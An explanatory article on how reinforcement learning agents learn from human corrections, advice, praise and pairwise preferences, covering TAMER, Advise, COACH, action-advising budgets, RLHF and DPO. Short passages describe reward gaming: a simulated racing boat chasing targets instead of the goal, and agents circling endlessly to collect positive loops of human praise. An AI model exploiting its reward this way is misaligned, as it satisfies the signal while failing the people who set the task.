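# Learning human preferences from corrections, advice and directional feedback

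## What can a person tell a learning agent besides a score?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In the standard setting, a designer writes the rule for calculating the reward before learning starts. This is easy for a board game (1 for a win, 0 for anything else) but hard for most other tasks. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable reward would be for a household robot. Rules that look sensible can also lead to unintended behavior. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) describe a simulated racing boat that earned the most reward by hitting special targets along the track instead of heading for the goal.

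A designer can instead let a person watch the agent and teach it. In one of the first papers on artificial intelligence, John McCarthy proposed an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn from what people told it (Najar and Chetouani, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*). Researchers have since built agents that learn from praise and scolding, spoken commands, gestures and pushes on a robot's arm. Some of these signals carry much more information than a score. All of them need an algorithm to turn the signal into a change of behaviour, and that step relies on an assumption about what the person meant.

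### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk to its owner, and an open laptop lies in the way. The state, s, is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. An action, a, is a move the robot can make in that state. The reward, R(s, a), is the number the robot receives for that move. The policy, π, is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count by giving a reward t steps away a weight of γ to the power t. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, and all rewards count equally when γ is 1.

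Two further quantities look ahead. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the robot first takes action a and follows the policy only after that. V is therefore the average of the Qs, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, and the advantage A is the gap between the two:

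V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For example, when the arm reaches the edge of the laptop, it could swing left around it (Q = 10), go straight over it (Q = 2) or take a longer detour to the right (Q = 6). An untrained policy goes straight half the time and takes each detour a quarter of the time, so V = 2.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 5. The advantages are +5 for left, −3 for straight and +1 for right. If the robot improves until it almost always goes left, and the Qs stay the same, V rises to nearly 10 and the advantage of the right-hand detour drops from +1 to about −4. The detour is as good as before, but the robot now usually does better. Human praise may well shift in the same way as a learner improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm, convergent COACH, based on the premise that it does.

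### One wish in six forms

The owner wants the robot to keep coffee away from the laptop. There are several ways to get that across.

| Signal | What the owner does | What the robot still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Enters −5 after the cup has crossed the laptop | Which move would have been better, and whether the −5 was for the route or the speed |
| Right/wrong | Says "wrong" after the same move | The same, and also how bad the move was |
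| Action advice | Says "go left" before the arm reaches the laptop | Why left, and what to do at a different desk |
| Directional correction | Nudges the moving arm to the left | How far left |
| Intervention | Takes hold of the arm and steers it round | Which parts of the steered path mattered |
| Comment | Says "I don't like drinks near my laptop" | Which movements satisfy the remark |

Human teachers freely mix these kinds of input. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tennis coach, who demonstrates a stroke, shows a better version of the pupil's attempt, calls out small changes of angle or force, and occasionally says "well done".

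Unlike the other kinds of feedback, the comment concerns the owner's goals and names no action. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that can use such comments. It splits free-form remarks into positive or negative sentiment about features of the task, then fits a reward function to those sentiments by regression. From the owner's comment it would extract a negative weight on "cup near laptop", which would still apply on another desk, where "go left" might be bad advice.

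### Guidance and feedback

Najar and Chetouani's survey classifies what it calls advice, meaning signals that a teacher can give without carrying out the task. Some advice is general, such as a written rule that the agent receives before it starts. The rest is contextual, meaning that it makes sense only in the state in which the person gives it, and the agent has to work out when it applies. Contextual advice is either guidance, which concerns future actions, or feedback, which concerns past ones. The narrowest guidance, such as "go left", leaves the agent only one action to choose from. Feedback is evaluative if it only rates what the agent did, and corrective if it also tells the agent what the right action was.

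Two of the six signals fit the scheme imperfectly. A nudge to the left gives the robot more information than "wrong" but less than the correct action, because it indicates a direction without a distance. Corrective COACH is an algorithm designed for this kind of input. A takeover is a demonstration, and the definition of advice excludes demonstrations because the teacher performs the task. However, Najar and Chetouani also list corrective demonstrations as a form of corrective feedback.

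The kind of feedback determines how much searching the agent has left to do. A robot that hears "wrong" while it is over the laptop must try something else and wait to hear whether that was right. This is easy with three possible moves, but a real arm can move in endlessly many ways. A corrective signal after the mistake shortens the search, and an instruction before the move can prevent the mistake. Teachers also seem to find evaluation limiting. In experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal that Najar and Chetouani review, people who could only reward or punish used the reward button to point the agent toward what it should do next. An algorithm that treats every press as a judgment of the last action misinterprets those presses. The agents learned markedly better once the teachers had a separate channel for guidance.

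### Four places where a signal can enter

A reinforcement learner uses rewards to compute values, values to compute a policy, and the policy to choose each action. Najar and Chetouani sort existing methods by where in this sequence the human signal enters. Let H(s, a) be the agent's running estimate of the score the person would give action a in state s, and let β be a weight that shrinks over time.

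In reward shaping, the agent adds the person's mark H, weighted by β, to its reward (R′ = R + βH) and then learns as usual, so the owner's "wrong" over the laptop also lowers the value of the earlier moves that led there. In value shaping, the agent adds the mark to its estimate of the action's value (Q′ = Q + βH), treating it as information about that action's whole long-term worth. Policy shaping changes the action probabilities instead of the rewards or values. One such method, Advise, multiplies the probabilities the agent has learned from reward by those it infers from the person's labels.

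Decision biasing interferes least with what the agent has already learned. When the owner says "go left", the arm goes left this once, but the advice doesn't directly change the policy or the values. If the trip goes well, the robot learns from that outcome as it would from any other successful try.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi classify feedback differently, listing four places where it can enter: the reward function, the policy, the exploration process and the value function. They put the removal of an action that a person has called "bad" under exploration, because it changes which actions the agent tries and not its policy. "Policy shaping" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

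### Why praise makes a poor reward

Reward shaping can go badly wrong, though it looks like the natural choice because people already think of praise as a reward. In one example, the coffee robot starts at a point S, in front of the laptop, and learns only from its owner's marks. Three moves take it round the laptop to a point F beside the owner, who gives +1 for each move. At F the robot can either hand over the cup, which earns +3 and ends the episode, or swing straight back over the laptop to S, which earns −2.

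Handing over the cup at the first opportunity earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. A lap round the laptop and back earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = +1, and the robot can repeat it for ever. Without discounting, one more lap is always better than stopping, so a robot that maximises its reward never delivers the coffee. This is a positive reward cycle, a path that returns to its starting point with a net gain. Discounting helps only if it is steep. At γ = 0.9, direct delivery is worth about 4.9 and endless circling about 3.6, so the robot delivers the coffee. At γ = 0.99, the values are about 5.9 and 26, so it keeps circling. The owner never approved of the circling, but marked each move separately, and those individually fair marks add up to a gain on every lap.

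People's rewards and punishments can add up to a net reward for going in circles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of a garden. They saw one move at a time and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. The marks for a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Most participants thought dogs were far-sighted enough to exploit such a loop, as 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total on the last day. The dogs followed a script in both experiments, so participants had no chance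 to see generous praise backfire and become stricter in response.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested agents that learned from their trainers. In a grid of 30 squares where the robot had to find water, 86.6% of trainers created at least one positive cycle, and agents reached the goal less often the more weight they gave to future reward. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one complained that only the punishment key had any effect. The article also reused marks that 19 people had given in an earlier study to a simulated car that had to climb out of a valley. When an agent maximised those marks with no discounting, all 19 sets led to the worst possible performance. Trainers' general tendency to be kind makes the problem worse. In two earlier data sets, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, even though some of their agents performed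 terribly.

One remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the robot considers only the mark for its next move. At F it then compares +3 with −2 and hands over the cup. But the owner has to supervise every kind of step, because marks used this way can convey what to do but not what the goal is. Knox and Stone found another remedy, which is to remove the end of the episode. If delivery sends the robot back to S for the next cup, a round trip with delivery scores 6 and a lap without it scores 1, so the useful behaviour now scores highest. With this change their agents learned successfully even at γ = 0.99, although agents that could not recompute all their values quickly still had trouble.

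Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a designer can safely add a reward for moving between two states if it equals the difference between their potentials, where a potential is a fixed number attached to each state. These differences cancel around any closed loop, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended. The owner's marks add up to +1 around the loop, so no potential can produce them. The theorem also applies only if the agent already has a sound reward, which a person teaching from scratch is still trying to supply.

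Researchers usually conclude that praise is a comment on an action rather than a reward for it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues draw this distinction in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. The results for the four entry points are also consistent with this conclusion. Najar and Chetouani judge that policy shaping performs best overall, and they quote an earlier comparison by Knox and Stone: "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does". The comparisons behind that judgement date from 2012 to 2015 and used small games and control problems, so they are better evidence against treating praise as a reward than for any particular alternative.

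### Comparing two behaviours

The most common way to train on human judgement today uses pairwise preferences instead of scores. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The owner of the coffee robot would watch one clip in which the cup goes round the laptop and another in which it goes over it, and pick the first. Najar and Chetouani class pairwise preferences as evaluative feedback, since the person is judging what the agent has already done.

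To learn from such choices, an algorithm needs a formula that links them to a reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every behaviour has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring a to b depends only on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2. If the detour is worth 2 more than the crossing, the owner should pick it about 88% of the time, and the other 12% counts as noise. A reward model is a neural network trained to output r in a way that makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. A second stage applies reinforcement learning to the policy, using the network's output as the reward. For language models,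 where a "behaviour" is a written answer to a prompt, this stage normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents these two stages as the usual procedure.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), leaves out the reward model. The derivation is short. If π_ref is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form: it multiplies π_ref(y), the starting probability of an answer y, by e to the power r(y)/β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

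r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The formula for the probability of each human choice then contains only the policy and the starting model, and ordinary gradient descent can fit it without reinforcement learning. In the 2023 experiments, DPO matched or beat the existing two-stage methods with almost no tuning. Both approaches are still used, and *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls the preference models they rely on pervasive in the later stages of language-model training.

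The formula assigns one number to each behaviour, so it cannot represent an owner who prefers a slow route to a wide one, a wide one to a high one, and a high one to a slow one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both this assumption of consistent ordering and the assumption that only reward differences count. A comparison also carries at most one bit of information. If both clips show the cup passing over the laptop, one a little higher than the other, the owner can only choose the higher. They cannot answer "neither, go round", even when that answer is obvious to them.

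## How does an agent use advice about what to do next?

To give the coffee robot action advice, the teacher looks at the state s and names an action a. The agent takes that action, receives a reward r from its surroundings, arrives in a new state s′ and updates its estimate of the action's value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated value of any action in the new state. The formula does not refer to the teacher. Learning agents already take occasional random actions, in case one turns out better than those they know, and advice replaces the random choice with an informed one. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, call advice a "particularly lucky form of exploration".

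How much the agent gains from advice depends on the values it starts with. Suppose going left completes the delivery and earns 10, and α is 0.5. If the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for every move, following the advice to go left once raises the estimate for "left" to 5, and the robot will choose it again unprompted. If it starts with 50 for every move, the same experience lowers "left" to 30, and the robot tries all the other moves before it returns to "left". Designers often choose high starting values to encourage exploration, but Torrey and Taylor found that student agents benefit much more from advice when the values start low.

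### Spending a limited budget

A teacher can't advise on every move. People run out of patience, communication may take a lot of resources, and too much advice can slow a student that differs a lot from its teacher. Torrey and Taylor limited the teacher to n pieces of advice and asked when it should give them. Their teacher was a trained agent with a fixed policy. It could see the student's states and actions but not the student's internal values, and the two only had to share a set of actions.

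The simplest rule, early advising, spends the budget on the first n states the student meets, when it knows least. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice matters. The teacher calculates

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

from its own action values, and speaks only if I(s) reaches a threshold t.

Suppose the coffee robot will pass through two states, and the teacher can give only one more piece of advice. In state A, two routes across an empty stretch of desk are worth 10 and 9.5. In state B, the route round the laptop is worth 10 and the route over it is worth −50. An untrained robot that picks at random loses 0.25 on average in A and 30 in B. With early advising, the teacher uses the advice in A if A comes first. If the teacher instead advises only when a state's importance exceeds a threshold of, say, 5, the teacher stays silent in A, which has an importance of 0.5, and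 speaks in B, which has an importance of 60.

That advice is still wasted if the robot would have gone round the laptop anyway. In mistake correcting, the student announces its next move and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the move is wrong. Many students can't announce their moves, so Torrey and Taylor also tried predictive advising, in which the teacher trains a classifier on the student's recent behaviour and uses it to guess the next move.

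The researchers tested the four rules in the arcade game Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Mistake correcting sped up learning the most. Predictive advising usually came second, and its guesses were right about 80 to 86% of the time when teacher and student perceived the maze in the same way. Importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising, which gave the more capable students no significant help. Teachers that averaged 2,600 points helped students that went on to outperform them. In a simpler task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, only about half the guesses were right, and predictive advising no longer did better than importance advising. The results overstate how well the rules that use a threshold would work in practice, because the researchers tried ten values of the threshold t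 for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best. A teacher with one student and one budget could not do this.

The importance formula also ignores every action between the best and the worst. If four moves are worth 10, 10, 10 and −50, a random choice is on average 15 worse than the best move. If they are worth 10, −50, −50 and −50, it is 45 worse, yet I(s) is 60 in both states. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, recognised that the range loses information and proposed the variance or the average absolute deviation of the values instead. Both of those measures are also the same for the two states, but the best value minus the average value would distinguish them.

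A deeper problem is that the teacher's values are accurate only if the student goes on to act as the teacher would. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) gives the example of a person playing Pac-Man who tries only to survive from moment to moment. A far-sighted teacher may recommend a move that helps only if a long sequence of good moves follows, which this player won't make. The mismatch is greatest early in training, when the student most needs advice. Fachantidis and colleagues suggest choosing advice that is good on average across the ways the student might act next, and they train the teacher by reinforcement learning to decide when to give advice.

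### Letting the student ask

All these rules need a teacher who watches constantly. Importance advising also needs the teacher to have a numerical value for every action, and a person doesn't have these values. In later work, the student decides when to ask for advice. It may ask when it is uncertain, for instance when several parts of its network give different values for the same action, or when a state is new to it.

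In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) used two neural networks to measure how new a state is to an agent. Counting visits works poorly in a game where the same screen almost never appears twice. One network has fixed random weights and turns each state into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the states that the agent trains on. Its error is small for familiar states and large for new ones, so the agent asks for advice when the error passes a threshold. Several agents learned together in this experiment, each with one budget for asking for advice and another for giving it.

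However, a student can be familiar with a state without knowing what to do there. If the teacher is away at the start, the student can revisit the same states until they no longer count as new, learn a poor policy, and then ignore the teacher when it arrives. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, fixed this by training the predicting network only on states where the student had received advice. A state then counts as new until the teacher has given advice there or in a similar state.

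An agent that asks for advice whenever it is uncertain can still waste questions. For example, a robot that can't tell which route is better in state A gains only a quarter of a point on average from the answer. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) propose that the agent first predict the possible answers, estimate how much each would improve its decision, and ask only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking.

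### Making one instruction last

In the basic scheme, a piece of advice affects only one move, so the student may have to ask again when it meets a nearly identical state. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave students 10,000 pieces of advice at the start of a run of 3 million steps, then trained a separate network to imitate the teacher on those examples. To judge whether a new state resembled the examples, the student ran this network 100 times, switching off random parts each time. If the outputs barely varied, the student could use the imitated advice in place of a random exploratory move.

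In the video game Pong, where the score is the student's points minus its opponent's, students finished on −2.78 without advice, 6.66 when they used each piece of advice once and 13.35 when they reused it. They reused advice about 73,000 times, seven times the original budget, although the network imitating the teacher matched what the teacher would have said in only 68% of cases. Gains in other games were smaller. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the corresponding scores were 26.9, 30.4 and 31.3, even though the network was right 85% of the time. Each figure averages only three runs. A follow-up paper, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), also used the same network to decide when to ask for advice. The student asks where the network's uncertainty is high and reuses old advice where it is low.

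A human teacher may want the agent to respond more predictably. Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, designed an agent that responds to advice as an object responds to a push. When the person says "right", the agent keeps going right until "friction" stops it after a set number of steps, and then its ordinary learning algorithm resumes control. To set that number, the designer multiplies the desired time between instructions (Krening and Feigh suggest 2 to 8 seconds) by the number of steps the agent takes per second. The agent also stores the advice for each state it passes through while following it. Whenever it returns to one of those states, it repeats the action, unless the person has since given different advice there.

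Krening and Feigh tested advice that stays in effect for several steps, using a game in which the agent must find an injured person and take them to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. When each instruction lasted five steps, a simulated teacher needed only "down" and "right" to guide the agent to a ten-step solution on its first attempt. Longer-lasting advice did worse in another simulation, in which the teacher spoke at random moments and often left the agent walking into a wall, a mistake that a person watching would have corrected at once.

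They then recruited 24 people with no expertise in machine learning, including a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each person trained two agents by voice, in random order, and stopped when satisfied or fed up. The Newtonian agent understood "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other agent learned by policy shaping from spoken praise and criticism, such as "good job" or "you're wasting time". After each session, participants rated the agent from 0 to 10 on frustration, performance, intelligence, how clearly it used their input and how quickly it responded. The Newtonian agent scored significantly better on all five scales in paired tests. It also took less time to train, finished the task in fewer steps and earned more reward, though people gave the two agents statistically equal amounts of input.

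The study compares two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from making instructions last. People gave one agent advice and the other evaluations, and that difference alone might explain the ratings. Software trained to detect sentiment in film reviews also processed the praise and criticism, and it may have misread some remarks. The finding about frustration is still useful, because simulated teachers never get annoyed and give up. Krening and Feigh also report that people get frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time, because they think it is ignoring them.

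### Language models as advisers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried language models as teachers, because they contain some knowledge about many tasks and don't tire. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, had a model read a text map of a small grid world every five steps and suggest the next move. The agent received the suggestion as an extra input alongside its view of the grid and learned from reward when to follow it. In the hardest of three tasks, picking up an object described by its location, the success rate after training rose from 17.2% to 29.5%. Perfect suggestions from a planning program raised it to 42.1%. In the easiest task, agents ended at or near 100% with or without suggestions, but those with suggestions reached 50% after 120,000 frames, compared with 1.08 million for those without.

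The researchers checked 30 suggestions by hand and found that 73% were the best available move. The gain on the hard task shrank when suggestions came every ten steps (18.9% success) and when the agent also received the task description as text (20.4%). The paper gives no margins of error for these rates.

Querying a model every few steps is expensive, and always following its advice can do harm. Shihab and colleagues used two small Qwen2.5 models, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, as advisers in the same family of grid worlds. With the smaller one, agents that never asked for advice earned an average return of 0.093 on a task of walking to an object. Agents that asked at nearly every step made 3,408 calls and earned only 0.056, because mediocre advice kept overriding a policy that was improving by itself. Agents that asked only when the predicted benefit exceeded the cost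 made 75 calls and earned 0.122. But agents that made the same number of calls at the start, a baseline called early advising that Torrey and Taylor used in 2013, did about as well. The benefit therefore came from asking rarely, and choosing when to ask brought no clear gain. On a second task, selective advice didn't help.

Another way to save calls is to have the language model write its advice once, as a short program that recommends an action in any state. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) tests this approach. The agent follows the program in half of its exploratory steps and moves at random in the other half, and it explores less often as training goes on. In the experiments, the advice sped up learning even after the researchers had replaced parts of the program with random moves.

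Language models can also receive advice. *AdviSD* (2026) describes a trained adviser that, before each response from a frontier model, either writes a hint or gives none. The hint goes into a temporary request and the frontier model's weights stay fixed, so only the adviser learns anything lasting.

### Who sets the goal?

When an agent uses advice to guide exploration, the advice changes what it tries but not its goal. Suppose the coffee robot's designer rewarded only fast delivery. The owner says "go left", and the robot goes left, arrives two seconds later than it could have and records a lower value for that route. Once it has also tried the direct route, which passes over the laptop, it will take that route whenever the owner is silent. The owner may reasonably feel ignored, even though the advice worked as designed.

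In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model watches replays and adjusts the agent's movements during training. They prove that the agent still converges to the best policy according to the reward, provided that the guided behaviour is at least as good as the agent's own in every state. They argue that this condition is easy to meet because the adviser can stop intervening once the agent is good enough, but the language model must then be able to judge when that is. The guarantee is also useful only if the reward is right, since good advice would otherwise help the agent reach the wrong goal sooner.

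For advice to affect the goal, the agent has to learn from the advice itself as well as from the rewards that follow. The Newtonian agent does this by letting stored instructions override its learned values. In the radiation game, the ten-step route passed beside the leak and earned a reward of 102. Four instructions took the agent on a safer twelve-step route, which earned 100, and it kept to that route in every later episode. An agent that treated the same instructions as exploration would eventually have found the shorter route and switched to it. But the Newtonian agent stores only which way to go in each place, not that the person wanted to avoid radiation, so on a new map they would have to direct it round the leak again.

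## How do "right" and "wrong" become changes to a policy?

Suppose the coffee robot has just swung left round the laptop, and its owner presses the button marked "right" rather than the one marked "wrong". Three well-known algorithms are based on different assumptions about what the press means.

| Algorithm | Assumed meaning of "right" | What the agent stores | Effect of a tenth "right" for the same move |
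| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER (2008) | "I give that move +1" | A predicted mark for each move | Almost none, because the prediction is already close to +1 |
| Advise (2013) | "That is probably the best move here" | The number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones | Multiplies the odds by the same factor as the first |
| Convergent COACH (2017) | "That was better than what you usually do" | Only the policy | Raises the move's probability slightly, because it is already high |

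### Predicting the person's marks

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed an agent that learns to predict the person's marks and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the agent keeps an estimate H(s, a) for each action and moves it toward each new mark f:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ f − H(s, a) ]

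If "right" counts as +1, α is 0.5 and the estimate for going left starts at 0, the first press raises it to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. The agent doesn't count later marks (in effect, γ is 0), so it gains nothing by circling the laptop. Ignoring later marks makes sense if the owner considers where a move leads before judging it. Learning then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, in which the agent fits a function to examples of moves and marks. The function usually takes features of the situation as input, such as the distance to the laptop, so a mark also affects the predictions for similar situations.

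Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris. Agents with human trainers cleared more than 50 lines per game on average by their third game and learned about ten times faster than the best agents of the time that had no teacher.

In Tetris, the trainer has time to judge each move, but many robots choose a new action several times a second. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the robot may have made more moves by the time the mark arrives. In fast tasks, TAMER divides each mark among the recent moves according to how likely the person was to be reacting to each one.

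### What is a "right" worth?

An agent that also receives rewards from its environment has to weigh them against the person's feedback. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways of doing this and found that action biasing and control sharing consistently did best.

With action biasing, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a), where Q is its own estimate of the action's value and B is a weight. The marks influence the choice but don't change Q. With control sharing, B is the probability that the agent takes the action with the highest H instead of following its own policy. In the versions that later researchers tested, B rises each time the person comments on an action and fades over time.

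Action biasing requires the designer to choose how much reward a label is worth, and the label itself gives no basis for that choice. Suppose the robot values going straight at 10 and going left at 6. If a positive label for going left is worth 1 point, the robot still goes straight, but if it is worth 100, the robot goes left.

### Treating labels as evidence

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, which treats each label as evidence about which action is right instead of converting it into a reward. The strength of the evidence depends on the consistency C, the probability that a label is correct.

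Suppose the owner has called going left "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If left really is right, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1 − C, so the labels together had probability Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If left is wrong, the two probabilities change places, which gives Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵘ. Assuming both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(left is right) = Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ / [ Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ + Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵘ ]

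Dividing the top and bottom by Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵛ leaves only the difference d = u − v:

P(left is right) = Cᵈ / [ Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ ]

With C = 0.8, the probability is 0.8 when d is 1, 0.94 when d is 2 and above 0.999 when d is 5. Five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones count the same as two "right" labels. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many the owner gives.

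This formula considers each action separately, so several could be right at once. Griffith and colleagues assume instead that the person has a single best action in mind for each state. A "right" for one action then counts against all the others, and a "wrong" counts in their favour. The probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

C^(d for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of d for all other actions)

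Dividing every action's expression by the same factor, (1 − C)^(sum of d for all actions), simplifies the weight of action a to [C / (1 − C)]^(d for a). Each net "right" label therefore multiplies an action's weight by C / (1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8. If the owner says "wrong" once after the robot goes straight, the weight for going straight falls from 1 to 1/4, while the weights for turning left and turning right stay at 1. The probabilities become 11% for going straight and 44% for each turn.

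The last step is to combine the probabilities from the labels with what the agent has learned from reward. In the experiments, the agent kept a range of plausible values for each action. It sampled from these ranges many times and counted how often each action had the highest value, which gave the probability that the action was best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the labels and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. This is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if their errors are independent.

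Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and its own policy gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The person has labeled the first action "right" two more times than "wrong" and hasn't commented on the second.

| | C = 0.8 | C = 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First action | 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192 | 0.3 × 0.55² = 0.091 |
| Second action | 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028 | 0.7 × 0.45² = 0.142 |
| Probability of the first after rescaling | 0.87 | 0.39 |

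The labels reverse the agent's preference if the teacher is fairly reliable, and barely change it if the teacher is close to guessing. An agent that gave the second action a 99% probability would need four net labels to reverse its preference at C = 0.8, and 23 at C = 0.55.

Advise also assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and makes mistakes only at random. A teacher who misunderstands the task makes the same mistake every time, and the formula treats each repetition as independent evidence. Five "right" labels for a bad move then make the agent almost certain that the move is good.

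### Advise against its rivals

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, played on a 25-square grid, the agent had to eat two pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, played on a 16-square grid, it had to cross a road without hitting a car or falling into water. A simulated teacher supplied the labels, so the researchers could control how often it commented and how often it was correct.

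The scores below compare each agent's total reward over 300 rounds with that of an agent that had no teacher. Zero means the teacher made no difference, and a negative score means that it did harm. (The published table has the settings for the unreliable and infrequent teachers the wrong way round. The order here follows the paper's text.)

| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
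| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always comments, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Comments half the time, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Comments 10% of the time, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
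| Always comments, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Advise did best with a perfect teacher and with one that rarely gave feedback. When the teacher was barely better than chance, Advise barely changed performance, while control sharing did very badly in Pac-Man. Action biasing clearly beat Advise in Pac-Man with the moderate teacher, which commented half the time and was 80% correct. Griffith and colleagues attribute this to action biasing giving feedback too much influence, which in this case pushed the agent further toward the goal. The comments were frequent enough to keep it from getting stuck in loops.

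Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C but left its rivals with settings tuned for a perfect teacher, which favours Advise. They partly addressed this by trying other exchange rates for action biasing. Large ones worked well with the moderate teacher, but in Pac-Man with the 55% teacher the best rate was zero, which means ignoring the person. A designer therefore needs some idea of the teacher's reliability with either method. With Advise, the designer can set it directly, as a probability that doesn't depend on the size of the game. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still sped up learning, while the other methods made almost no difference until they were retuned.

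The researchers also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the teacher was 80% correct and the agent assumed 55%, the benefit nearly vanished. Assuming 100% made the agent learn faster than assuming the true value, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare. The tests involved no human teachers, whose errors and silences are harder to model.

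Counting labels state by state also fails when an agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that uses noisy labels to estimate whether an action is right, including in states nobody has labelled. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

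### The same step, praised and punished

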